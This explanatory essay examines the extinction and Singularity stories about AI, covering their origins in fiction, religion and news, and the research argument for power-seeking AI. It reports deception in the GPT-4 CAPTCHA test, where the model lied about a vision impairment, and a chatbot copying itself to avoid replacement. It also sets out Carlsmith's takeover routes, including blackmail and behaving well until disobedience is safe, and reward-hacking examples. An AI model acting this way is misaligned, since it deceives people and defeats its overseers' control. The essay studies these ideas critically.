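# Human extinction and the Singularity in public ideas about AI: what the two stories get right and wrong, and how they shape debate

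## The two stories and what it means to call them misconceptions

Popular discussion of the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often returns to two stories. In the extinction story, people build machines more capable than themselves, the machines turn on them, and everyone dies. In the Singularity story, progress in AI speeds up until it suddenly transforms the world. Illness and want disappear, and people merge with machines through brain implants or by moving their minds into computers. Each story is related to a question that researchers study. The first is whether people could keep control of very capable AI, and the second is how fast AI could improve itself. Some of these researchers call the stories misconceptions. Many people who think the research is misguided also use that word, but they mean something quite different by it.

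### The terms

AI refers to computer systems that do tasks for which people use intelligence, such as writing, recognising faces or planning a delivery route. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) uses a common definition of intelligence from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition is based on results and does not involve feelings or awareness.

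Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a page on the critics' website AI Myths, rightly points out that a basic calculator already beats every human at arithmetic, so a definition that required beating humans at only some tasks would include calculators. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that is only roughly level with humans across the board.

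Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers or users intend, or ought to intend. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls systems misaligned when their goals "conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society more broadly". Those parties often want different things, so a system can be aligned with one party but not the others, as when it does exactly what a fraudster asks.

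The term "existential risk" causes the most trouble. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), applied it to any risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, as endurable rather than existential, because humanity could eventually recover. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* gives both Bostrom's definition and a shorter one from the philosopher Toby Ord, a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord lists three forms this could take: humans could die out, civilisation could collapse beyond recovery, or civilisation could survive but remain permanently in a terrible form.

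That last outcome is an existential catastrophe that doesn't have to kill anyone. If a tyranny like Bostrom's ten-year one were worldwide, policed by machines, and could never be overthrown, everyone might still live out a natural lifespan.

*Homo sapiens* could also end without an existential catastrophe. Both philosophers count humanity's successors as part of humanity. Bostrom writes that if people became a different biological species, through evolution or by altering themselves with technology, this need not be a catastrophe in any sense. So whether the merger at the end of the Singularity story would be a disaster or a triumph depends on what comes after it.

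Some philosophers would rather narrow the term "existential". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) shows that writers on both sides switch between "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme", and proposes reserving "existential" mainly for extinction. That would be tidier, but it would leave no name for Ord's permanent dystopia or for disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, whether or not people die. Writers can avoid the confusion without narrowing the term by saying "extinction" when they mean extinction.

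The philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects the idea of the Singularity, describes it as a sustained period of exponential or faster growth in machine intelligence, lasting at least until machines exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026, *AI going rogue?*). The word also has other meanings.

### AI in December 2026

Powerful AI already exists. Current systems are well short of superintelligence as defined above, but they go well beyond what most people meant by a computer program ten years ago. They now work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. An AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, judged that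 brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Microsoft AI (October 2026), in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, reported that its system got 83 per cent of very hard simulated medical cases right, against 36 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, found that two OpenAI models could break into its hardest simulated company network unaided, though their safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. AI systems still fail in ways that include invented information, flawed code and misleading medical advice, and no combination of current methods eliminates these failures entirely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*.

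### Stories as frames

A story can mislead without containing a false sentence, because of what it emphasises or omits. Communication scholars call this framing. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) describes a frame as a selection of some aspects of reality that a text makes more noticeable or memorable. A frame typically includes a definition of a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example is American news during the cold war. Reporters presented certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression, and endorsed US support for the other side as the remedy.

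An experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman recounts, shows how much the selection can matter. Subjects chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the cautious programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent did when the same programme was described as one under which 400 would die.

The two stories about AI fit Entman's scheme easily.

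| | Extinction story | Singularity story |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Machines too powerful to stop | Bodies and minds too limited |
| Cause | The machines' hostility, or their makers' pride | Biology |
| Moral judgement | People should not have built them | Progress is good and nobody can halt it |
| Remedy | Switch them off, or never build them | Build faster, then merge |

Neither column includes the companies that build AI, the laws that govern them, or any harm short of extinction. Bareis and colleagues criticize scholars for a similar omission, since almost none of the 81 peer-reviewed papers they reviewed on AI and existential risk dealt with the chips, money and politics on which AI development depends. Correcting a story's false claims does not fix such an omission. The omission also doesn't prove any effect on readers, as Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee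 that it influences them.

### Three ways for a popular belief to be mistaken

A belief about AI, such as the belief that it will become conscious, hate us and kill us, can be a misconception in three ways. It may be false, it may be held with more confidence than the evidence allows, or it may misreport what researchers argue, whether or not it is true. A belief can have one of these faults without the others, and people who accuse each other of misconceptions often have different faults in mind.

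This story is a forecast, so nobody can yet check it against events. We can examine its causal reasoning, though, and the first step, which ties danger to consciousness, is weak. VanRullen, who uses "consciousness" to mean the felt side of experience, argues that intelligence and consciousness are separate dimensions and that danger rises with intelligence. On this view, making an unintelligent machine conscious would not make it more intelligent, and so would not make it more dangerous. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell making a similar point. If you have analysed a program and found that running it will destroy the human race, learning that the program will also be conscious does not change your prediction.

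VanRullen allows exceptions in both directions. A conscious AI might feel empathy, which would make it safer. But some advanced abilities might require consciousness, in which case only a conscious AI could become capable enough to threaten everyone. A conscious AI that was mistreated might also turn on people, much as in a film plot. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) adds the case of an AI that only believes it is conscious. It might reason, on utilitarian grounds, that its own welfare outweighs everyone else's, and kill all humans out of moral conviction. These cases are speculative, but they show that consciousness could matter indirectly. An AI that feels nothing could still do harm, just as a guided missile can.

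The belief's confidence is harder to justify, because experts disagree about AI consciousness. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness* (2026), reports that in 2023 David Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, thinks current systems are already conscious. Experts also disagree about what the leading theories imply. Schwitzgebel interprets integrated information theory as granting a little consciousness to some existing AI, while VanRullen lists it among the theories that rule out AI consciousness on conventional chips. The claim that AI "will kill us" is also too confident. According to ASIS International's account of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts find loss of control implausible and others find it likely enough to matter. Being certain that no AI will ever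 be conscious, or dangerous, is equally unjustified.

The belief that uncontrollable AI would be conscious misreports the best-known researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of superintelligence, discuss consciousness in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a supplement to their 2025 book. They expect a machine to match human feats without human experience, much as a submarine crosses the water without swimming as people do. But the public did not invent the link, since Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable share of the papers in their sample describe uncontrollable AI in terms of mental states such as consciousness or sentience. One paper defines intelligent machines as sentient ones, and another predicts that AI will develop motives once it grows aware of its "own mortality".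 The sample leaves out the books and blogs where much of the safety debate takes place, so it is weak evidence about the views of Yudkowsky's circle. It does show that some researchers make the link, so it is too quick to say that researchers don't.

### Who accuses whom

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and asked them to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from it. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe.) The published answers flatly contradict one another. One respondent named the idea that AI will eventually destroy humans, and another named the habit of ruling catastrophe out. A third named the belief that people can turn off an AI that behaves badly, and a fourth the belief that the danger comes from rogue AI rather than slow damage to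 society, such as fake news and growing inequality. Field printed only a selection of answers, and about one in ten of the people he approached took part, so the replies are not evidence of how common each view is.

Critics of the extinction story say that the public mistakes speculation for fact. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits, in *Scientific American*'s *AI Is an Existential Threat* (2023), called fears of catastrophe "overblown and misdirected". Part of his case is out of date. He wrote that AI was far from being able to plan the steps needed to, say, shut down traffic lights so that its user could get a restaurant table, but AI agents now routinely plan and carry out long chains of steps. He also argues that people who hand their judgements to machines get worse at judging, which does not depend on AI being weak, since better machines make handing over those judgements more tempting.

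In the same year, an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price (2024) replied in *Big bang, low bar* with a rule from risk management: the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. He roughly estimates that commercial aviation has one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from AI that threatens the species. Price's rule is a reason to investigate the extinction story, but a reader could accept his argument and still think the story very probably false.

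Safety researchers have the reverse complaint, that the public mistakes a serious argument for a film plot. An early example is *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, a 2014 World Economic Forum article by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. He wrote it when remarks by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were drawing press attention. The first mistake was to think that the case for concern assumed human-level AI was coming soon. Muehlhauser expected it later than most AI scientists did, but wanted safety work to start early because he thought it would take decades. The second was to imagine AI that "wakes up" and wants people dead. The worry was that a machine would destroy humanity as a side effect of using every available resource for some other goal. He conceded that these points alone did not establish a serious threat, and reported that leading AI scientists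 gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 8 per cent.

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that later called for a six-month pause in AI training, extended the list in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, an undated page that relies on a 2015 poll. The page mocks newspaper articles illustrated with armed robots for combining as many as three misconceptions, about consciousness, evil and robots. It argues that a superintelligence would need only an internet connection, not a body, and that the real worry is competence, not malevolence, just as people who build a dam over an anthill do so without hating ants. It also counts as myths both the certainty that superhuman AI will arrive this century and the certainty that it won't.

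One entry is now out of date. The Future of Life Institute called it a myth that people worried about AI think superhuman AI is only a few years away. Most of them did expect it to take decades at the time, but a widely read scenario of human extinction has since appeared under the title *AI 2027*. The older lists corrected people who feared the wrong thing. UniSC's *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, written by a safety researcher in February 2025, instead corrects people who are not afraid, and the first myth on its list is that AGI is just science fiction.

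Field's survey offers these researchers some support. Of his respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have similar reasons to survive and gain resources, and it is a central part of the safety argument. Respondents who knew it better were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suspects that scepticism comes partly from unfamiliarity. But the correlation is weak (−0.23), and it would also appear if people who already worry were more likely to read about the subject.

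Yudkowsky and Soares do not regard the fear of extinction as a misconception. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is its thesis. As Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* explains, they concluded that nobody really knows how to align advanced AI, and that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would therefore be fatal, whoever built it. In their view, someone who fears a hateful robot is wrong about the cause but right about the outcome. Their title is unqualified, though, and the spread of expert opinion counts against that much certainty.

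## How fiction, religion and news coverage tell the two stories

The hateful robot that safety researchers complain about is older than the electronic computer. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", a factory makes artificial workers and sells them cheaply. People stop working, governments buy robots as soldiers, and women stop having children. Then the robots revolt and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes them as artificial biological entities, so they have more in common with Frankenstein's creature than with a metal machine or a computer program.

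Film-makers later moved the revolt into computers and varied the motive. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) the ship's computer, HAL, kills most of the crew, turning on the two waking astronauts when it learns that they may disconnect it. In *The Terminator* (1984) an American defence network called Skynet decides that all humans are a threat, starts a nuclear war and sends humanoid machines after the survivors. In *The Matrix* (1999) the machines have already won, and humanity is disempowered rather than extinct, because they keep people alive in pods as a source of energy and occupy their minds with a simulated world.

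The film *Transcendence* (2014) combines the two stories. A dying AI researcher has his mind copied into a computer and becomes enormously powerful. He heals the sick, then links their minds to his own. His frightened former colleagues help the government destroy him with a computer virus. The ending hints that he had meant well.

### Four hopes and four fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fiction and non-fiction works about intelligent machines and sorts their contents into four hopes, each paired with a fear.

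| Hope | What people want from AI | Paired fear | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Much longer lives | Inhumanity | People lose their identity and become more machine than human |
| Ease | Freedom from work | Obsolescence | Nobody needs people any more |
| Gratification | Machines that meet every desire | Alienation | People prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance | Power over others | Uprising | The machines turn on their owners |

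The extinction story comes from the bottom row. The Singularity story draws mostly on immortality and ease. The top row helps explain why people disagree so sharply about merging with machines. The hope and the fear in that row can describe the same operation, which one person sees as escaping death and another sees as ceasing to be human.

The hope for military dominance turns into the fear of an uprising in a few steps. A government wants weapons that will beat a rival's. A weapon that waits for orders may lose to a faster one, so the government lets the machine choose its own targets and tactics. The enemy will try to fool it or shut it down, so the designers make both hard to do. The government then has the weapon it hoped for, but its own generals cannot easily fool it or shut it down either. In a Cambridge lecture, Dihal made the general point that the qualities a machine would need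 to fulfil our hopes are the same ones that would let it choose not to.

A machine that could turn on its owners still needs a reason to do so, and screenwriters usually supply fear, resentment or a wish to be free. Cave and Dihal treat control as the difference between each hope and its matching fear, so the same weapon is reassuring while its owners control it and terrifying once they don't.

In Britain at least, the extinction story was more widely known than the Singularity story. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, asked people in the UK which of the eight ideas they had come across in the media or in conversation. Some 44 per cent had heard that computers might become more powerful than us, but only 19 per cent had heard that AI might let us live forever, and 13 per cent that it might make us more machine than human.

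### Why the machines have bodies and bad intentions

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), produced with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, summarises four workshops with more than 150 experts. It reports that the best-known English-language stories give AI a human body and portray its effects as extremely good or extremely bad.

The explanations for how film and television portray AI have little to do with the technology. Film and television need actors, so intelligent machines get faces and often exaggeratedly male or female bodies. A perfect world makes a dull plot because nothing goes wrong in it. Studios also prefer to fund films that resemble earlier successes, which helps explain why a sixth *Terminator* film was on the way in 2018. An analysis of over 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the workshops, identified control,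 or the loss of it, as a recurring motif in films about AI.

There are plenty of exceptions. In Homer's *Iliad*, golden attendants with minds and voices faithfully serve the god Hephaestus. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels describe a society governed by benevolent AIs. Non-fiction can be as extreme as film. When *Transcendence* came out, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists wrote in a newspaper that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and that people would want it to end war, disease and poverty, among other things.

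The project's best-known finding is a contrast between Western and Japanese fiction. The press release, the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), set the "hyper-aggressive" Terminator against Doraemon, a robot cat who is a friend to humans. The report itself drew on workshops about the English-speaking West and mentioned Japan only as a subject for future research. Its two Japanese examples were Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, and Tetsujin-28, a giant remote-controlled robot that makes no decisions of its own. The contrast may well be real, but a few famous characters can't establish it, and counterexamples are easy to find. In the Japanese film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), a fugitive artificial mind hijacks people's brains and then asks a cyborg police officer to merge with it.

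Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020 about the stories they thought dominated public discussion. The interviewees mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL. One said that Hollywood has two main plots, the Terminator story and the Pinocchio story of a machine that longs to be human, and that both are more about people than about AI. Another described HAL as a system whose designers had ranked the mission above the lives of the crew. That specification mistake is much closer to what alignment researchers worry about than Skynet in *The Terminator* is. Several interviewees complained that these films rarely show the programmers, so the plot becomes a contest between humans and machines in which no company or engineer is responsible for anything.

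Almost all of the experts Chubb and colleagues interviewed thought superintelligence belonged in fiction. One expected the future to look "more like Google than like The Terminator". Those judgements predate ChatGPT, and some are now out of date. For example, one interviewee said that no AI system could do anything like what most humans can do, which no longer reasonably describes today's agents. Chubb and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied what experts believe the dominant stories to be, not the stories themselves. Their finding about what these stories leave out has held up better. One interviewee said that much of AI's everyday benefit comes in factories, farms and postal sorting, where stories are seldom set.

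Official documents can also refer to fiction. Isaac Asimov invented his Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, for stories whose plots often depend on the laws going wrong. Dihal, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, calls them "a storytelling device" and finds it slightly terrifying that a 100-page US Navy report referred to them.

### Apocalypse and salvation

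Some scholars trace the two stories to religion. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, compares predictions about AI with Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which the faithful suffer in a corrupt world until God overthrows their oppressors, creates a perfect world and raises the righteous in new, purified bodies. In the Singularity story, the affliction is ageing and death, the new body is a computer or an enhanced human body, and technological progress replaces God as the force that guarantees the outcome. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) repeats a mocking name for the Singularity, "the rapture of the geeks".

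The anthropologist Beth Singler found the same pattern among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. At a conference in Britain, she heard a speaker urge an audience of about 60 to work towards ending suffering in all sentient beings. Others looked forward to leaving Earth in bodies that might not be recognisably human. When Singler said their search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded rather like talk about God, they strongly denied it.

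Her darker example comes from LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare might punish everyone who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. It might even recreate the dead as simulations to torment them. Other members compared this idea, now known as Roko's Basilisk, with the hell they had heard about in Sunday school and with Pascal's wager, the argument that the stakes of eternity make it prudent to believe in God. Yet in the forum's 2016 survey, 84 per cent of those who answered a question about religion held no religious views.

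The comparison with religion works better for the Singularity story than for the extinction story. Roko's Basilisk, an odd speculation about punishment, resembles hell, but most people who fear extinction have never heard of it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it on the forum and hoped that it was false. The plain extinction story has a catastrophe but no new world afterwards and no one to enjoy it. Čapek added a new world at the end of *R.U.R.*, where two robots fall in love and the last man alive sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

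### What an origin can show

An idea about AI can have this ancestry and still be true. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, and physicists built them three decades later. City AM's opinion article *Malevolent superintelligence?* nonetheless treats the ancestry as a refutation. It describes Bostrom's example of a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips as "straight out of The Sorcerer's Apprentice, a poem from 1797". In Goethe's poem, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot stop it. The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show whether engineers could stop a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal.

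The origins of the two stories do matter in a more limited way. The Royal Society's account of plots and budgets suggests that writers would fill films with murderous robots whether or not AI was dangerous. If so, widespread fear of murderous robots is not evidence of danger, since just as many people would have that fear if AI were safe. Someone who realises this loses one reason to believe the extinction story but gains no reason to believe the opposite, and has to rely on other evidence. The same goes for the Singularity story. A longing to escape death would make mind uploading attractive whether or not it was possible, so its appeal is not evidence that it is possible.

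Religious patterns are also easy to find, even in warnings about dangers for which there is ample physical evidence, such as nuclear war and climate change. These warnings describe a guilty present and a coming disaster, and urge us to change our ways.

Grba's criticisms are stronger when he leaves ancestry aside. He objects that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would come about. He also sees no reason why software that optimises a set goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. The second objection fails against Bostrom, who expects machines to seek power as a means to other goals. Still, both objections address the argument itself, so a defender can answer them with reasons.

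### The stories in the news

Journalists were telling the extinction story when there were only a handful of computers in the world. Oxford University Press (2018) describes British press coverage of Alan Turing's work from the 1940s onward. One newspaper called a pilot model of his ACE computer "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb", and another article imagined that humans might die out as "victims of their own brain products". Newspapers also predicted that machines would make many essential workers redundant, so this early coverage already included the two main worries about AI in today's press.

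Seventy years later, the Royal Society's workshops found that many British print and online outlets chose a picture of the Terminator for articles on AI safety. The workshops attributed this to deadlines and advertising, because a familiar and alarming picture is quick to find and attracts readers.

*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, examines British news articles that present AI as an existential risk. It uses critical discourse analysis, which means reading texts closely to see whose views and interests their wording favours. Horváthová notes that news stories about AI often refer to fiction that once seemed purely speculative. According to earlier research she cites, some voices dominate the news because powerful institutions can choose when to meet journalists, set the agenda and control the language they use, and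 because newsrooms under pressure to attract readers lean towards fear and novelty.

This kind of study can show how reporters tell the extinction story and whom they quote. But Horváthová chose articles that captured significant moments in the debate, not a random sample, and the Royal Society based its remark about the Terminator on discussion rather than a count. Neither source can be used to estimate what share of AI coverage is about extinction, or whether that share has grown since.

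### The CAPTCHA test

Distortion in a single anecdote is easier to measure when the original record is public. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, test early versions. ARC wanted to know whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. One of its tests involved CAPTCHAs, the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs.

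The Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* reproduces most of the transcript. ARC told GPT-4 in the prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and should hire a human to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a paid service that solves them. ARC also supplied an account at TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, along with a fake name, Mary Brown, and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 could not use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and typed back what appeared on the screen.

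GPT-4 wrote a job description offering $20, and a worker opened the account. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and planned to give it to another copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. The researcher replaced that plan with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then asked the worker for help and got an answer, but a second puzzle appeared. The worker asked, apparently half joking, whether GPT-4 was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the second puzzle too, but the puzzle had already timed out, and the researcher ended the test.

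So humans chose the plan, provided the false identity and got the attempt going again when it stalled. GPT-4 came up with the excuse itself. ARC withheld the exact wording of some prompts, but the published text contains no instruction to lie.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model, reduced all this to a few lines. It included the worker's question, the reasoning and the excuse, but left out the supplied account, the hint and the failed login. A reader could easily conclude that GPT-4 had come up with the scheme. But the same section reported that GPT-4 was "ineffective" at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, and Vice included that finding in its news report. The finding applied to early versions of a 2023 model and does not show what agents can do in late 2026.

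The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the anecdote famous. On the American talk show *Morning Joe* in autumn 2024, he said that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on CAPTCHAs and that "what it did" was go to a website where you can hire humans. This made ARC's instruction sound like GPT-4's own idea. He concluded that AI could already manipulate people, and one of the hosts called the example terrifying. He was more accurate in his *New York Times* article that September, which *What Happens When the Bots (and AI) Compete for Your Love?* (Tony, 2024) reprinted in full. There he named ARC and said that the experimenters had instructed GPT-4 to get past the puzzles. But he left out the supplied account and the hint, and he said that the worker had helped GPT-4 solve the puzzle without mentioning that the login failed. He also took the episode to show that GPT-4 has the equivalent of a "theory of mind",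 the ability to work out what someone else is thinking, though one well-aimed excuse is weak evidence for that.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) restored much of the missing context and called Harari's version "wildly misleading", but its own account is also flawed. It correctly names ARC, but then says OpenAI's researchers gave the instructions. It also describes the hint as a nudge for an AI that had forgotten what it was doing, when GPT-4 had a plan, though a useless one. The magazine had already corrected an earlier description of how the humans intervened. The essay plays down GPT-4's excuse as the kind of plausible text that chatbots exist to produce, since the internet is full of complaints about CAPTCHAs from visually impaired people. That may well explain where the excuse came from, but the essay never mentions that GPT-4 had just written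 that it should hide being a robot, which is the part of the record that best supports Harari. It also suggests that companies publish such anecdotes as advertising, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that the document containing this one calls the product ineffective a few lines before it.

The essay similarly criticizes Geoffrey Hinton. In a lecture in July 2025, Hinton described a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server, which he took as a sign that it did not want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine compares his account with transcripts from the testing group Apollo Research, in which the prompt told the model to pursue a goal "at all cost". Hinton told the magazine that he had relied instead on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, so the transcripts may be from a different test than the one he had in mind.

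Two months after the Quanta essay, Fortune (2026) published an extract from Robert Wright's book *The God Test* with another version of the story. Wright correctly says that humans gave GPT-4 the goal of recruiting TaskRabbit workers. He then says that the model had to "read the room" to deceive one of them, and credits the experiment to Microsoft.

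## The extinction story and the argument researchers make

Retold anecdotes about CAPTCHAs and self-copying chatbots are weak evidence that AI would try to seize power, but the argument for worrying about this never depended on them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published its main steps by 2014, nine years before GPT-4. They describe roughly the same outcome as the films, with people losing control of their machines and perhaps dying, but give different reasons for it.

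In the usual film plot, a computer becomes conscious, decides that people are its enemies and suddenly attacks them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives one of the most careful versions of the research argument. In this argument, people build very capable AI that makes plans, and some of it has goals its makers did not intend. Power helps with nearly any goal, so this AI tries to gain and keep it. It succeeds, and humanity permanently loses control of its future.

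### From a wrong goal to a takeover

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI with three properties. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes plans and carries them out. It also understands the world well enough to work out what it could gain from having power over people. Such a system doesn't need feelings, a body or superintelligence, since it could be mediocre at many things and still outperform every human at hacking.

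Engineers could give such a system the wrong goal by rewarding the wrong thing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes the argument but gives good examples of this. In one, researchers rewarded a simulated agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but collecting keys became a goal in itself. Where keys were plentiful, the agent collected them and ignored the chests.

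Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect the same problem on a much larger scale. They argue that engineers grow modern AI more than they design it, adjusting billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right without knowing what the numbers mean. They compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food. This produced people who like sweetness and who later invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence's goals would be about as far removed from what it was trained for, and would be unlikely to include human welfare. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because evolution cannot look ahead, while engineers can test a half-trained system and correct it.

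Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily notice that its goal was foolish and choose a better one. Carlsmith gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent would make it better at losing, but it would not start trying to win. In the same way, a machine could learn exactly what people mean by "good" without adopting it as a goal.

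This thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rightly criticizes writers for defending this modest claim and then relying on a stronger one, that AI is likely to be hostile. Whether bad goals are likely depends on how engineers train AI, which the orthogonality thesis does not cover.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attacks the thesis more directly. It calls stories about machines with absurd goals highly unrealistic. Evolved intelligence, it argues, is "inherently value-laden", because living things learn whatever helps them stay alive and do well. That may be true of organisms, but it gives little reassurance about AI, because an intelligent being can have values that are bad for others, as a fox's are for chickens.

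The next step is instrumental convergence, which Omohundro proposed in 2008 and Bostrom generalised in 2012. Survival, resources and self-improvement help with so many different goals that many intelligent agents are likely to seek them, whatever else they want. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". An agent would also have a reason to stop people from changing its goals. If someone reprogrammed a paperclip-making machine to minimise paperclips, there would be fewer of them, so by its present goal the machine should prevent the change. HAL's attack on the astronauts who might disconnect it therefore makes sense even if HAL has no fear of death.

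Finally, the AI has to succeed in gaining power. Carlsmith lists ways it might do so, such as stealing or earning money, breaking into computers, running many copies of itself, and paying, persuading or blackmailing people. He also lists obstacles, such as the expense of chips and laboratories, the difficulty of hiding them, and the defenders' own AI. People could lose out to many competing systems rather than a single Skynet, much as chimpanzees have lost out to humans although no single human rules the world. An AI might also behave well for years while open disobedience was too risky, so there need not be a sudden revolt. Killing people would be one of several possible means, and it would not require hatred. Carlsmith's conclusion concerns human disempowerment, and extinction is only one form it could take.

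### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Several researchers have tried to state the claim about power mathematically. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of it on which most later theorems build. They imagine an agent that moves between a finite number of situations, called states, and collects a reward in each. The agent is optimal, meaning it always follows the course that brings the most reward over time. They define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward the agent could collect from there across many ways of assigning the rewards.

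A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent can either accept permanent shutdown or enter a room where it can settle in one of two places. These three final states are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, in an unknown order. Shutdown is worth 3 in only two of the six possible assignments, so the agent does best by avoiding it in the other four. If the room had 99 places to settle, and all 100 final states had different values, shutdown would be the best choice in only 1% of the assignments.

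The theorem generalises this. If one set of options contains a copy of another, the larger set is the better choice under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the smaller one. Turner and colleagues apply a related result to the video game Pac-Man. Under most ways of assigning rewards, an optimal player avoids immediately being eaten, even though most of those rewards have nothing to do with the game's real score.

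The proof assumes a perfect agent in a finite world it can observe completely. Real AI systems are not perfect, but later work loosened that assumption. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result to agents that are nearly optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends it to any decision-maker whose choices change in a certain way when someone changes a setting, such as its goal.

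A bigger difficulty is that "most" here means most rearrangements of the rewards, all counted equally, but engineers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. The step that matters most for the extinction story is the one from keeping options open to taking resources at everyone else's expense, and they offer it only as a conjecture.

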